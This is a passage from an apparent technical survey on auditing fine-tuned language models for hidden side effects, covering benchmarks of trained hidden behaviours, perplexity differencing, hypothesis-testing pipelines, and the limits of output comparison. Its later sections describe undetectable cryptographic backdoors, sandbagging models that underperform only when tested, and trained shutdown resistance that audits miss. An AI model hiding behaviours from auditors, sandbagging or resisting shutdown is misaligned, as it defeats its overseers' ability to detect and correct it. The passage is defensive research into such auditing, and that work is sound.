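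Sheshadri and colleagues taught each behaviour in two ways. One used 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other used 40,000 documents that described the behaviour, written as reports on a fictional model called PRISM-4. The models often admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers then trained them not to, also in two ways. One was supervised fine-tuning on answers that did not reveal the behaviour. The other also used the original confessions as examples of what not to write, and its models confessed less often. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two ways of teaching them and the two ways of preventing confessions gave 56 models.

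An automated investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questions each model, with or without an additional tool, and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeds if a language model judges any of the guesses to be right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each model and tool. Ten guesses is generous, and a real auditor would have to check each one.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which has a second language model write many openings of plain text and then collects the target model's continuations, raised this to 58.0%. None of the benchmark's own tools compares the target with its original model.

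Success rates depended heavily on how a model had learned its behaviour. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents, which implies an average of only about 31% on those trained on conversations. This gap is to be expected, because the tool continues plain text and the documents are plain text. Strong results on document-trained models may therefore not carry over to real fine-tuning, which more often uses conversations.

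An investigator that could read the top-ranked continuations from perplexity differencing had an average success rate of 0.73. It was right almost every time on the document-trained models, which implies a rate of roughly one half on the rest. Perplexity differencing improved the success rate more than any tool previously tested on the benchmark, and most of the gain remained when the reference was an unrelated OLMo model.

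Adversarial decoding is closer to logit diff amplification. It amplifies the logit differences between the fine-tuned model and a reference model to bring out tokens too improbable to appear in ordinary samples (*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, 2026). On AuditBench, it performed as well as a method that simplifies the change in the weights. That method succeeded on 85% to 98% of models trained on documents but only 18% to 38% of those trained on conversations (*SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, 2026), so adversarial decoding is probably also weaker on conversation-trained models. It also worked when the reference was a model with a safety prompt instead of the original model.

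An investigator has to generate revealing text and also interpret it correctly. AuditBench's investigator never had the target model continue plain text in two thirds of the runs in which it could have. In other runs, the investigator had summaries of conversations in which the target model became steadily more enthusiastic. This was the hidden behaviour, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy.

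## Confirming a side effect and naming it

An odd completion, or a token whose probability often rises, suggests a side effect but doesn't confirm one. The auditor picked it out of thousands because it looked striking, and if it came from amplified text, the behaviour may be far rarer in ordinary use. To confirm the side effect, the auditor has to state exactly what changed and test that statement on new prompts.

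### Testing one hypothesis

Suppose a developer fine-tuned a model to write database queries, and amplified text from the updated model contains advice to an ill user to consult a psychic. All the figures in this example are invented. The auditor writes down the hypothesis that when a user describes a physical symptom and asks what to do, the updated model recommends a psychic more often than the original model. This specifies the situation, the behaviour and the direction of the change. Before collecting any answers, the auditor also decides what counts as a recommendation, how many answers to collect and how large a difference would matter, here 1 percentage point.

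The auditor then writes 400 new prompts that cover many symptoms and phrasings. Reusing the prompts that produced the lead would exaggerate the difference, since the auditor noticed them only because the models differed there. The original model, the updated model and a control model fine-tuned on database queries from another source each answer every new prompt once, without amplification and with the sampling settings that users get. A grader then marks the answers that recommend a psychic, without knowing which model wrote them.

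| Model | Answers recommending a psychic | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 of 400 | 0.5% | 0.1% to 1.8% |
| Control | 4 of 400 | 1.0% | 0.4% to 2.5% |
| Updated | 22 of 400 | 5.5% | 3.7% to 8.2% |

At such low rates, the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side can include impossible values. For the original model, it would run from −0.2% to 1.2%. The table uses Wilson's formula, which avoids this:

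$$\frac{r + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $r$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of answers and $z$ is 1.96. The formula also works when the count is zero. If none of the control's 400 answers had recommended a psychic, the upper limit on its rate would be about 1%.

The updated model's rate is 5.0 points above the original's. The 95% interval is 2.7 to 7.7 points (by Newcombe's method, which combines the two Wilson intervals), entirely above the 1-point threshold. The difference from the control is 4.5 points (2.1 to 7.3), so training on database queries in general doesn't explain the change. If the control had also recommended a psychic in 5% of its answers, the auditor couldn't have attributed the change to this developer's data.

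The auditor also has to find out where the behaviour stops. Suppose the original model recommends a psychic 3 times on 400 prompts about money worries, and the updated model does so 5 times. That difference is well within sampling error, so the auditor should mention only physical symptoms in the finding.

When a behaviour is too rare to confirm by sampling, the auditor can write out the crucial words of the answer and compare the log-probabilities that the two unamplified models assign to them on new prompts. A consistent rise confirms that the updated model is more likely to write those words, but not that any user will see them.

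### A pipeline that proposes and tests hypotheses

An auditor with many leads, or with none, can automate much of this work. Pope and colleagues built a pipeline that needs only the two models' answers:

1. **Group the prompts by subject.** The persona statements already have 135 categories. A program sorts the stereotype prompts into 50 groups of similar meaning, and the third collection, 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, into 15.
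2. **Collect answers.** Both models answer the same prompts at temperature 1, in at most 112 tokens.
3. **Split the prompts.** The pipeline uses some prompts in each group to propose a hypothesis and holds out the rest to test it. All answers to one prompt stay on the same side of the split.
4. **Propose.** For each group, GPT-5 reads 20 answers from each model and describes how they differ in about 100 words or fewer, with instructions to focus on content more than style.
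5. **Score blind.** A cheaper model, Qwen3-Next-80B, reads the hypothesis and one held-out prompt with its answer. It rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the original model, without knowing which model wrote it.
6. **Test.** A Mann–Whitney test checks whether the original model's answers tend to get higher scores. The pipeline then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to the p-values.
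7. **Summarize.** GPT-5 reads the hypotheses that passed and lists recurring themes.

The Mann–Whitney test compares the score of every answer by the original model with that of every answer by the updated one. Suppose the scores are 80, 60 and 55 for the original and 70, 40 and 30 for the updated model. The original's answer scores higher in 7 of the 9 pairs, or 78%. This share equals the area under the ROC curve (AUC), for which 0.5 is chance. With $N$ scored answers, half from each model, the AUC has to reach about

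$$0.5 + \frac{z_{1-\alpha}}{\sqrt{3N}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the significance level and $z_{1-\alpha}$ is the matching number of standard errors. For 135 hypotheses, the strictest Benjamini–Hochberg threshold is 0.05/135, and with 400 answers the AUC then has to reach 0.60. The threshold loosens as more hypotheses pass, so a lower AUC can be enough.

The calls to outside models cost about $0.09 per hypothesis, so testing the 200 hypotheses from all three collections would cost about $18, which most auditors could afford.

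### Recovering 36 known personas

To see whether the pipeline could find a known difference, Pope and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with the same model instructed to adopt a persona, such as a Hindu, a narcissist or someone interested in music. They tested 36 personas four times each, and for each one counted only hypotheses from the 35 groups of prompts about the other personas. On average, 34.6 of the 35 groups produced a hypothesis that passed the test. About 65% of the groups produced one that described the right persona, and every run had at least one such match. A language model judged the matches, and it agreed with two human raters about as often as they agreed with each other.

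Recovery varied widely by trait. The desire to influence the world showed up in 88% of groups. Opposition to LGBTQ rights showed up in only 10%, because the model rarely expressed it even when instructed to. Belief in gun rights showed up in 46%, mainly on prompts about related subjects, so an auditor could find such a trait more often by choosing more varied prompts.

This was an easy test, because an instruction to play a character affects almost every answer. The average AUC was 0.94, compared with averages between 0.58 and 0.74 in the experiments on models with altered weights.

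### Distillation, editing and unlearning

Those experiments covered three kinds of change. The table shows how many hypotheses passed, averaged over three runs.

| Change to the model | Persona statements (of 135) | Stereotype prompts (of 50) | Misconception questions (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation: Llama 3.1 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
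| Knowledge editing: ten facts replaced in Llama 3 8B | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning: Llama 2 7B trained to forget Harry Potter | 0 | 10.0 | 0.7 |

The distilled model reasoned step by step, as its training intended. Less predictably, it also refused harmful requests more consistently, presented itself as an AI without goals of its own and favoured human oversight. Pope and colleagues suggest that it picked up these behaviours from DeepSeek's model, which had extensive training on human feedback. However, the original was a base model with no training as an assistant, so ordinary assistant training might have had the same effect. A control fine-tune could show which explanation is right.

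After the ten edits, the model brought up politics in unrelated answers. It mentioned Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as exiles or political prisoners. One edit had made Tirana, the capital of Albania, the answer to a question about where a man lived when he died, and another had done the same with Tajikistan. The model also turned ordinary questions into surveys with rating scales. A standard test, which compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" after each persona statement, had shown an average shift of only about 0.015.

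The evidence is weaker for the hypotheses that the edited model was also more willing to justify deception or to escape human control. The hypothesis about escaping a sandbox (a restricted test environment) had an AUC of 0.58 on its own group of prompts and 0.49 on the others, which is no better than chance.

The unlearned model more often left blanks, gave vague answers and got facts wrong when completing sentences about real people and institutions. Harry Potter did not appear in any of the hypotheses about these changes. The effect was mild, with a highest AUC of 0.64.

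On the persona statements, GPT-5 was required to propose differences between the original and unlearned models, and the test rejected all 135 of them. This is encouraging because the test was most sensitive there, with 400 scored answers per hypothesis compared with 120 for distillation and 200 for editing. But nobody knows whether the two models behave identically on those prompts, so the result can't show how often the pipeline raises false alarms.

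The results also depend on the model that scores the answers. For knowledge editing, an average of 29 hypotheses per collection passed with Qwen as the scorer, but only 14 with a Gemini model and 17 with GPT-5 nano. With all three scorers, distillation appeared to change the model the most and unlearning the least.

A description that passes the test helps another model tell the two versions apart. But many descriptions combine several claims, such as claims about tone, honesty and political content, and one accurate claim can be enough for the whole description to pass even if the others are wrong. The themes in the final summary are also not statistically tested separately. An auditor should therefore split an important description into single claims and estimate a rate for each, as in the psychic example.

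### A simpler baseline

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* describes a method that looks for differences within individual pairs of answers before grouping them. Both models answer 1,000 prompts from real conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between each pair of answers, and a program groups similar differences, ignoring which model showed them. Gemini then condenses each group into a hypothesis, such as "provides short and concise answers", and assigns it to the model that showed the behaviour more often. If that model accounts for less than 65% of the differences in the group, the method discards the hypothesis.

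A judge then reads pairs of answers to 500 new prompts, in random order, and picks the answer in each pair that shows the behaviour more strongly, or picks neither. Two numbers summarize the verdicts. Frequency is the share of pairs for which the judge picks an answer. Accuracy is the share of those picks that match the hypothesis, and guessing would give 50%.

| Models compared | Hypothesis | Accuracy | Frequency |
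|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before and after training on risky financial advice | The updated model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% |
| The same | The updated model's answers are much shorter | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, stable and preview | The preview uses tables | 96.5% | 11.4% |
| The same | The preview uses headings and distinct sections | 70.0% | 87.4% |

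Ranking these findings by frequency would put the harmful advice last, although it matters most. The 100% accuracy for that finding was measured on only about 17 pairs, so its 95% interval is 82% to 100%. The finding about tables is easier to trust because the researchers counted tables with a simple program, which found them in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's.

According to the paper, the method missed the Gemma model's trained assumption that its user is a woman because the prompts rarely brought it out. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to do so, and when the researchers sampled 200 answers to each of those from both models, fewer than 7% assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the models. The assumption did appear with prompts such as "What should I wear to a wedding?", so a suitable prompt set might have exposed it. The judge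 was also unreliable. In two answers about packing for Morocco, it classified the phrase "especially for women" once as an assumption about the user and once as general advice. A person should regrade a sample of answers before an auditor relies on a judge's rates.

The paper also tried to build hypotheses from token probabilities. Both models scored the same answers, and the researchers ranked each position by

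$$\frac{\text{KL}}{H_1 + H_2}$$

where KL is the KL divergence, estimated from the top 20 tokens, and $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the two models' entropies. Dividing by the entropies favours positions where each model is confident but they disagree. The researchers then sampled 20 short continuations from each model at the highest-ranked positions and had a language model describe the differences. Most concerned formatting, such as whether a heading began with "##" or was in bold. The published examples all come from the two Gemini versions, which differ largely in formatting anyway, so the method may do better on models that differ in more important ways.

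### Agents that question both models

Fixed prompts can miss a behaviour that only an unusual question triggers. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind instead gave a language-model agent access to two models and let it write its own prompts. The agent had ten turns and could request up to five answers at a time from each model. The team told it to assume that the models were identical, look for evidence against this, try to refute its own hypothesis about how they differed, and report "no difference found" if that hypothesis failed. They ran the agent 50 times per pair of models, with a different opening prompt each time.

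It found specific differences between Gemini versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused requests about weapons or violence, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only when the user mentioned self-harm. In stories about a "brave" member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always made the hero male and often named him Elias Thorne. Another language model selected these as the most interesting of nearly 50 findings per pair. The team only spot-checked them, so they still need the kind of test described above.

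Google DeepMind also tested the agent on changes it had planted, such as answering in French whenever the prompt was under 30 words long. The agent was generally better at finding the changed behaviour than its trigger. In one case it found that a model's Python indentation had changed, but not that this happened only when the prompt mentioned an animal. With subtle changes like this, an agent that could query both models almost always did better than one that could query only the altered model. When the two models were identical, the agent rarely reported a difference.

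Like the baseline, the agent missed the Gemma model's assumption about its user. It instead found shorter answers, less formatting and fewer reminders that the model is an AI. The team attributes the miss to the model's many other side effects, but real fine-tuning can also have many side effects, and they can hide the change that an auditor most needs to find.

Five answers per prompt is also a small sample. If a model shows a behaviour in 5% of its answers, there is a 77% chance that none of the five will show it. Agents are therefore best at finding frequent behaviours, and their findings need to be checked on larger samples. Google DeepMind expects that using separate agents to propose and test hypotheses would reduce false alarms.

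### Was the change intended?

To judge whether a confirmed change was intended, the auditor should get the aims of the fine-tuning in writing before showing the developer any results, because almost any change can seem intended afterwards. The auditor should also read those aims narrowly. If the aim was "shorter answers", cutting small talk counts as intended, but dropping a warning about drug interactions does not.

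The training data can then help explain the change. Suppose that in the psychic example, 600 of the 20,000 training examples query a sample database of psychics' appointments. No example recommends a psychic to anyone who is ill, and the developer wanted only better queries, so the change is a side effect, and the 600 examples are a plausible source. To test this, the developer can replace them with queries about a dentist's appointments and train again. If the rate falls to about 1%, as in the control, the psychics' database was probably the cause. Pope and colleagues had a similar clue in the edits that mentioned Tirana and Tajikistan, but they did not repeat the experiment without those edits, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

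If the data contain clear examples of the behaviour but the stated aim doesn't mention it, the auditor should ask whether the developer knew about them. The developer may have included the examples on purpose and left them out of the description, or may have collected them by accident. An outside auditor who can see neither the aims nor the data can report only that the change is undocumented.

### Predicting side effects from the data

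Reading the data before training would take less work than any of these tests if it revealed the side effects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people and language models can predict side effects this way. It cites a case in which business-skills data used to train Claude Opus 4.7 made the model less honest, which Anthropic discovered only after release.

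The researchers used automated search to create data sets that look ordinary but cause one of eight behaviours in models trained on them, such as resisting shutdown, encouraging drunk driving or acting distressed. Each has about 150 prompts with answers. One contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. The search produced 6,575 such data sets using a small Qwen model, and 72% of them had the same effect on all five other models tested.

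Twenty-one machine-learning researchers then read samples from 64 data sets and chose which of the eight behaviours each data set would cause. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same.

| What counts as correct | Chance | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour that the data set causes | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Only the behaviour that the search aimed for | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

Chance is as high as 50% in the first row because many of the data sets cause several behaviours. About 67% of them cause resistance to shutdown, so giving that answer every time would have scored higher than the researchers did. GPT-5.6 Sol also usually gave that answer when it missed the intended behaviour, so the second row better shows how much it could infer from the data.

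Even there, the options were given, which made the task easier than a real audit, but Ye and colleagues had searched for misleading data, which made it harder. The effects of ordinary training data may be easier to predict. Some of the effects also disappeared when the researchers trained on the same data again, which no reader could have predicted from the data.

An auditor can, with little effort, use a language model to predict side effects and then test those predictions after training, but the predictions can't replace comparing the two versions' token probabilities. The auditor also shouldn't dismiss a confirmed change just because nothing in the training data seems related to it.

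### What to put in an audit report

Google DeepMind has its agent begin each report with one line on what the difference is and when it occurs. The agent then lists counts for each model, the number of prompts on which the difference held, the variation within each model, its confidence and any exceptions. Another person would need more than this to repeat the work. The table lists what to include, with invented entries for the psychic example.

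| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Finding | When users describe a physical symptom, the updated model recommends a psychic in 5.5% of answers (3.7% to 8.2%), the original in 0.5% (0.1% to 1.8%) |
| Models | Checkpoint identifiers for the original, updated and control models, and the control's data, training recipe and random seed |
| Set-up | Chat template, system prompt, temperature, sampling cut-offs, numerical precision, software versions and hardware |
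| Source of the lead | Amplified text with α = 1; the amplified rate is not an estimate of the real one |
| Hypotheses tested | 12, including 9 that failed; this one has a p-value below 0.001 after correction for all 12 |
| Prompts and answers | All 400 prompts on symptoms and 400 on money, with every answer and its grade |
| Grading | The definition of a recommendation, the grader's version and instructions, and its agreement with a person on 100 answers |
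| Control | 1.0% (0.4% to 2.5%) |
| Intention | Not among the developer's written aims; possible source in 600 training examples, not yet tested by retraining |
| Limits | English only, single questions only; no sign of the behaviour on money worries |

The report should include the failed hypotheses so that readers can check the correction for multiple tests. If the prompts or answers are too sensitive to publish, the auditor can give them to a second reviewer. The reviewer should be able to regrade the stored answers without running any model, then collect new answers to see whether the difference reappears.

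## What output comparison can miss

An audit can confirm one side effect and miss others, or find none when some exist. The simplest reason is that both models run only on the text the auditor supplies, so side effects that appear only on other text go undetected.

### Behaviour tied to an untested condition

A side effect may depend on a condition, such as a subject, a format or a phrase in the system prompt. If 1 in 10,000 web pages meets the condition, a test set of 1,000 pages has about a 10% chance of including at least one.

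In *Conditional misalignment*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The fine-tuned model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, and its TruthfulQA score matched the original model's. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user in the prompt was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. When a question about making money quickly mentioned the maritime industry, the rate rose from 0% to 4.3%.

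An auditor who had read the recipes might have thought to ask about fish, but some datasets contain no such clue. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), every training example was appropriate in its own context, so a search for bad examples would have found none. The fine-tuned models nevertheless repeated the behaviour in contexts where it was wrong. Misalignment on questions about gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% before fine-tuning to 29.2–51.1% after it.

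It is unknown whether token probabilities would have exposed the fish model on ordinary questions, because the researchers measured only sampled answers.

### Undetectable backdoors

Someone who wants to hide a behaviour can do much better than this. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a malicious trainer can give any classifier a backdoor that nobody can find by comparing outputs. A classifier sorts inputs into categories, for example loan applications into approved and refused. The backdoor uses a digital signature scheme, in which only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check one. It works as follows:

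1. The trainer builds a signature checker into the model.
2. An ordinary application contains no valid signature, so the model gives its usual answer.
3. To use the backdoor, someone with the key makes tiny changes to an application, for instance in the last digits of the amount, so that it contains a valid signature. The model then reverses its answer.

An observer who can query both the original and the backdoored classifier cannot feasibly find an input on which they differ, as long as nobody can feasibly forge the digital signatures that activate the backdoor. That assumption is standard in cryptography but unproven. A similar backdoor in a language model could leave every logit unchanged on any text the auditor could find, so full logits would be no more useful than samples for detecting it.

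The proof covers observers who see only outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that stay hidden from someone with the weights and the training data, but only in simple models, such as networks with one hidden layer. The trainer creates these backdoors by tampering with the random numbers used in training.

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues extended the stronger result to neural networks in general. They assume that the developer obfuscates the finished network, converting it into a form that computes the same function but that nobody can feasibly understand. Their version for language models also needs a steganographic function, which hides information in ordinary-looking text. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

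In ordinary fine-tuning, by contrast, whatever the model learns has to come from the training examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that this limits an attacker who can only choose the labels of poisoned examples. If training on a set of labelled examples can teach a model to recognize triggers, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule.

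Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the simple rule, a list is a trigger if the number at one secret position is at least 512. Under the complex rule, a list is a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, leaves a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The table gives each side's accuracy with 10,000 triggers, where 50% is chance.

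| Rule | Backdoored models | Defender's models |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| Complex | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

The defender couldn't reconstruct the complex rule, but the attacker couldn't install it either.

This result is of limited help to an auditor because the defender starts with labelled examples of triggers. Kaneko notes that reconstructing a trigger rule is a different problem from detecting that a backdoor exists. In another experiment, the defender found examples by searching for them, which worked for moderately complex triggers. However, the search used the model's weights and the exact sentence that the backdoor produces, and an auditor usually doesn't know that sentence.

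Output comparison therefore cannot certify that a model from an untrusted supplier has no backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking instead that the supplier carried out the training honestly, although this is hard when the supplier also designs the training. The theory matters much less to developers who audit their own fine-tuning, because a signature checker would have to be built into the model deliberately.

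### Test models that leak

The evidence that output comparison works comes largely from model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known behaviour, and that behaviour may be too easy to find. Perplexity differencing revealed it in most of the models tested, often without a backdoor's trigger, and the method's developers consider this a weakness of the models. Fine-tuning had made them generally prone to the behaviour, so it appeared even in unrelated text.

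A tool that relies on behaviours leaking into unrelated text may miss those that don't leak. The developers expect that a more capable, strategically deceptive model would not reveal its aims when asked to continue random openings. The same concern applies to logit diff amplification and Diff Mining when they use unrelated text.

The developers propose that anyone who builds a model organism with a hidden behaviour should check that perplexity differencing can't find it. That would make the models more realistic, but researchers couldn't then use them to judge perplexity differencing, because the models would have been selected so that it fails on them.

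The method's failures give some idea of what a behaviour that doesn't leak looks like:

| Model | Trained behaviour | Highest-ranked text |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging models from the UK AI Security Institute | Underperforming on purpose | No sign of underperformance; in one case, frequent double negatives, a trait added as a distraction |
| User Gender, the Gemma model described earlier | Assuming that the user is a woman | No clear sign in the top 100, a few in the top 200 |
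| Cat preference | Liking cats | Cats mentioned about as rarely as before, but one top-ranked text said that Qwen's writing reflects the interests of cats |

The first two behaviours depend on situations that a random opening rarely creates. A sandbagging model underperforms only when it is being tested, and its wrong answers probably look like ordinary mistakes, to which the original model wouldn't assign especially low probabilities. The User Gender model shows its behaviour only when the answer to a question depends on the user's gender. The text-comparison baseline and Google DeepMind's agent also missed this behaviour, so the problem isn't specific to perplexity differencing.

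The missing evidence for the cat preference, by contrast, was probably in the token probabilities, since Diff Mining succeeded on a model with the same kind of preference. A small rise in the probability of "cats" shows up in the logits, but it seldom makes "cats" the most likely next token, so greedy text hardly changes. The developers think that more continuations might have revealed the preference.

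### Are accidental side effects easier to find?

One reply to these concerns is that accidental side effects should be easier to find than the behaviours in many model organisms, because nobody has trained the model to hide them. Perplexity differencing also exposed emergent misalignment, which gives this argument some support.

But a developer can hide a side effect without meaning to. If most of the training data show good behaviour, the model can learn to behave badly only in contexts that resemble the bad examples. *Conditional misalignment* found this after three kinds of training that a developer might consider safe:

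| Training | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, prompts resembling the bad data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 harmless conversations | near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% |

The second row is fairly reassuring because the additional training removed nearly all the misalignment, even with the coding prompt. The third row is more troubling because earlier research had concluded that such data were harmless. GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either kind of prompt, so the prompt alone did not cause the misalignment.

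The condition that triggers an accidental side effect usually comes from the training data, so a developer can look for the side effect by adding the data's subjects, formats and system prompts to the test set. This is harder for a deliberate backdoor, whose trigger could be anything.

The condition that triggers a behaviour can be surprising. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds a system prompt during training that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable, so that the model is less likely to show it without that prompt. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with a system prompt that told it to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. They then asked the model its name, in the answer format used in the training data. The model almost never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but nearly always did with the training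 prompt. It also did so at substantial rates when the system prompt told it *never* to adopt unexpected characters.

An auditor should therefore test the training prompts along with their paraphrases and opposites. The results also varied between training runs that differed only in random seed. With a system prompt that asked for funny role-playing, some models never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so 90% of the time. If a developer retrains a model, even on the same data, the old audit may no longer apply.

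### Faults that both versions share

Output comparison measures change, so it misses faults that both versions share equally. Suppose the original and the updated model both recommend a psychic in 5.5% of answers about physical symptoms. If their token probabilities are also the same, the KL divergence is zero, no token rises or falls, and there is no difference to amplify. An agent like Google DeepMind's would correctly report no difference, even though both models have the fault.

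Comparing two model versions can make a fault look smaller than it is if the original model already had it to some degree. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, the Llama models already had relatively high rates of misalignment on questions about physical safety, and fine-tuning added at most 6.3 percentage points. An auditor who reported only this increase would fairly describe the effect of fine-tuning but understate the total misalignment that users encounter.

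A comparison misses any fault that the updated model shares with the reference model, so the choice of reference determines which faults it can show. If the reference is the original model and that model was already fine-tuned, the comparison won't show the side effects of the earlier fine-tuning, because both versions have them. A reference from another model family can expose some of these side effects, but models from different developers may have learned the same faults from similar web pages. It is safer to measure how often the updated model misbehaves and judge that rate without subtracting another model's.

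### Small differences that grow

Two models can agree closely at every token and still write different answers. Suppose that at each position there is a 0.5% chance that the updated model picks a token the original wouldn't have picked. Over an answer of 500 tokens, the chance of at least one such token is

$$1 - 0.995^{500} \approx 92\%$$

Most of these tokens will be harmless synonyms, but some will lead to a different answer. Comparing single tokens can miss this, as the "Yes" or "No" test did in the knowledge-editing experiment by Pope and colleagues.

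Differences can also add up over a task with many steps. Suppose a model is reorganizing a company's files, and fine-tuning has made it 0.2 percentage points more likely to skip a backup at each step. Over 50 steps, it has about a 10% chance of skipping at least one backup that the original model would have made. It then has to work with files it can't restore, which the original would rarely have had to do.

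Scoring fixed text misses such situations unless the auditor includes them in the text, and sampled answers must be long enough to reach them. Pope and colleagues sampled only short single answers, and they suggest extending their method to conversations with several turns, since some differences may appear only there. For a model that carries out tasks, an auditor should have both versions complete whole tasks and compare the outcomes.

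### Large differences that do no harm

A larger change in token probabilities is not necessarily more harmful. The table shows two hypothetical changes at the start of an answer. At the second position, the remaining tokens keep the same probabilities relative to one another.

| Change at one position | KL(updated‖original) |
|---|---|
| "Sure" falls from 70% to 30%, and "Certainly" rises from 30% to 70% | 0.339 nats |
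| In reply to a dangerous request, the first word of a compliant answer rises from 0.1% to 2% | 0.041 nats |

The harmless change has eight times the divergence of the dangerous one, even though the dangerous one makes the model 20 times as likely to begin complying with the dangerous request. If the model answers thousands of prompts with "Certainly", those positions will fill the top of the list ranked by divergence, and an auditor who reads only the first 100 will not reach that request.

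This is a common problem in real comparisons. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite ended every response with an extra line break and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did not, so the two models differed at the end of every answer. In the User Gender comparison, the agent reported changes that appeared to be real, such as puzzle answers without any working, but they were not the change the researchers had trained.

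Large changes can be improvements. Pope and colleagues found larger changes after reasoning distillation than after knowledge editing, but many of the changes from distillation were improvements. The edited model, however, may be willing to justify deception, which would be concerning.

An auditor can reduce the problem by making the two models' styles more alike. When one uninteresting behaviour dominates the top of the list, the auditor can change the system prompt so that the reference model also shows the behaviour or the updated model stops. For example, an instruction to answer in one plain paragraph would remove many differences in formatting. This technique was proposed along with perplexity differencing, but tested there only briefly and by hand. Because a new system prompt can itself hide a side effect, the auditor should also keep the results from the original set-up. Ranking the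 four parts of the test set separately also helps, because changes in style on web pages then can't push safety-relevant requests off the list.

### Internal changes with quiet outputs

A model can also change considerably inside while its outputs barely change. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) proves that this is mathematically possible. Just before the softmax, a language model represents the text so far as a vector. Each token in the vocabulary also has a vector, and the model calculates the token's logit from these two vectors. If two models give exactly the same probabilities on every text, then under a mild condition one model's text vectors are a linear transformation of the other's, such as a rotation or a stretch. But if the probabilities are only nearly the same, the vectors can be arranged quite differently.

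The proof uses two models that almost always agree on the top token but arrange the other tokens differently. As the token vectors get longer, the top token's probability approaches 100% and the KL divergence approaches zero, but the text vectors stay just as dissimilar. Suppose both models give the top token 99.99%. The original model gives 0.009% to a second token and 0.001% to a third, and the updated model swaps those two values. The third token is now nine times as likely, but the KL divergence is only 0.00018 nats, which an auditor could easily mistake for rounding error.

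Nielsen and colleagues also found dissimilar representations in image classifiers that performed about equally well. But they had trained those networks separately, whereas a fine-tuned model starts from the original's weights, so its representations have less opportunity to change. The theorem shows that such dissimilarity is possible but doesn't estimate how often fine-tuning causes it.

If two models are close under a distance based on how log-probabilities vary, their representations are guaranteed to be similar. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) studies whether closeness in logits also implies similar representations. It considers only the last representation before the softmax, so its results don't extend to earlier layers. For an auditor, these results are another reason to save the log-probability differences of improbable tokens as well as the KL divergence.

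*Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (Chen, Pal and colleagues, 2025) studied models trained with RMU, an unlearning method that removes hazardous knowledge by pushing a model's internal activations on hazardous text towards a random vector. The unlearned version of Yi-34B wrote visibly incoherent answers to questions about hazardous subjects. On 3,000 general-knowledge questions, its answers were as fluent as the original's, with no discernible difference in perplexity under GPT-2.

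Chen and colleagues then trained small classifiers to tell the original models from the unlearned ones. For RMU, classifiers that used activations were substantially more accurate than those that used the text of the answers. The researchers report that detection accuracy can exceed 90% even on prompts unrelated to the unlearned subject.

This shows that a model's text can stay fluent after a large internal change, but it doesn't show that the change is hidden in the logits. The model calculates its logits directly from the activations measured in this experiment, so the full logits would normally contain nearly the same information. GPT-2's perplexity measures only how fluent the text is. Comparing the probabilities that the two models assign to the same fixed text might have revealed the difference.

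Blackwell, in *The Internal–Output Decorrelation*, makes a much stronger claim, that in large models internal change and output change move in opposite directions. He fine-tuned Llama models of three sizes on four sets of text and measured how far their internal features and their token probabilities moved. These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter model:

| Training text | Internal change | KL divergence from the original |
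|---|---|---|
| Advertising copy | 340.2 | 0.478 |
| Seneca's letters | 99.5 | 1.24 |
| Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations* | 77.1 | 0.72 |
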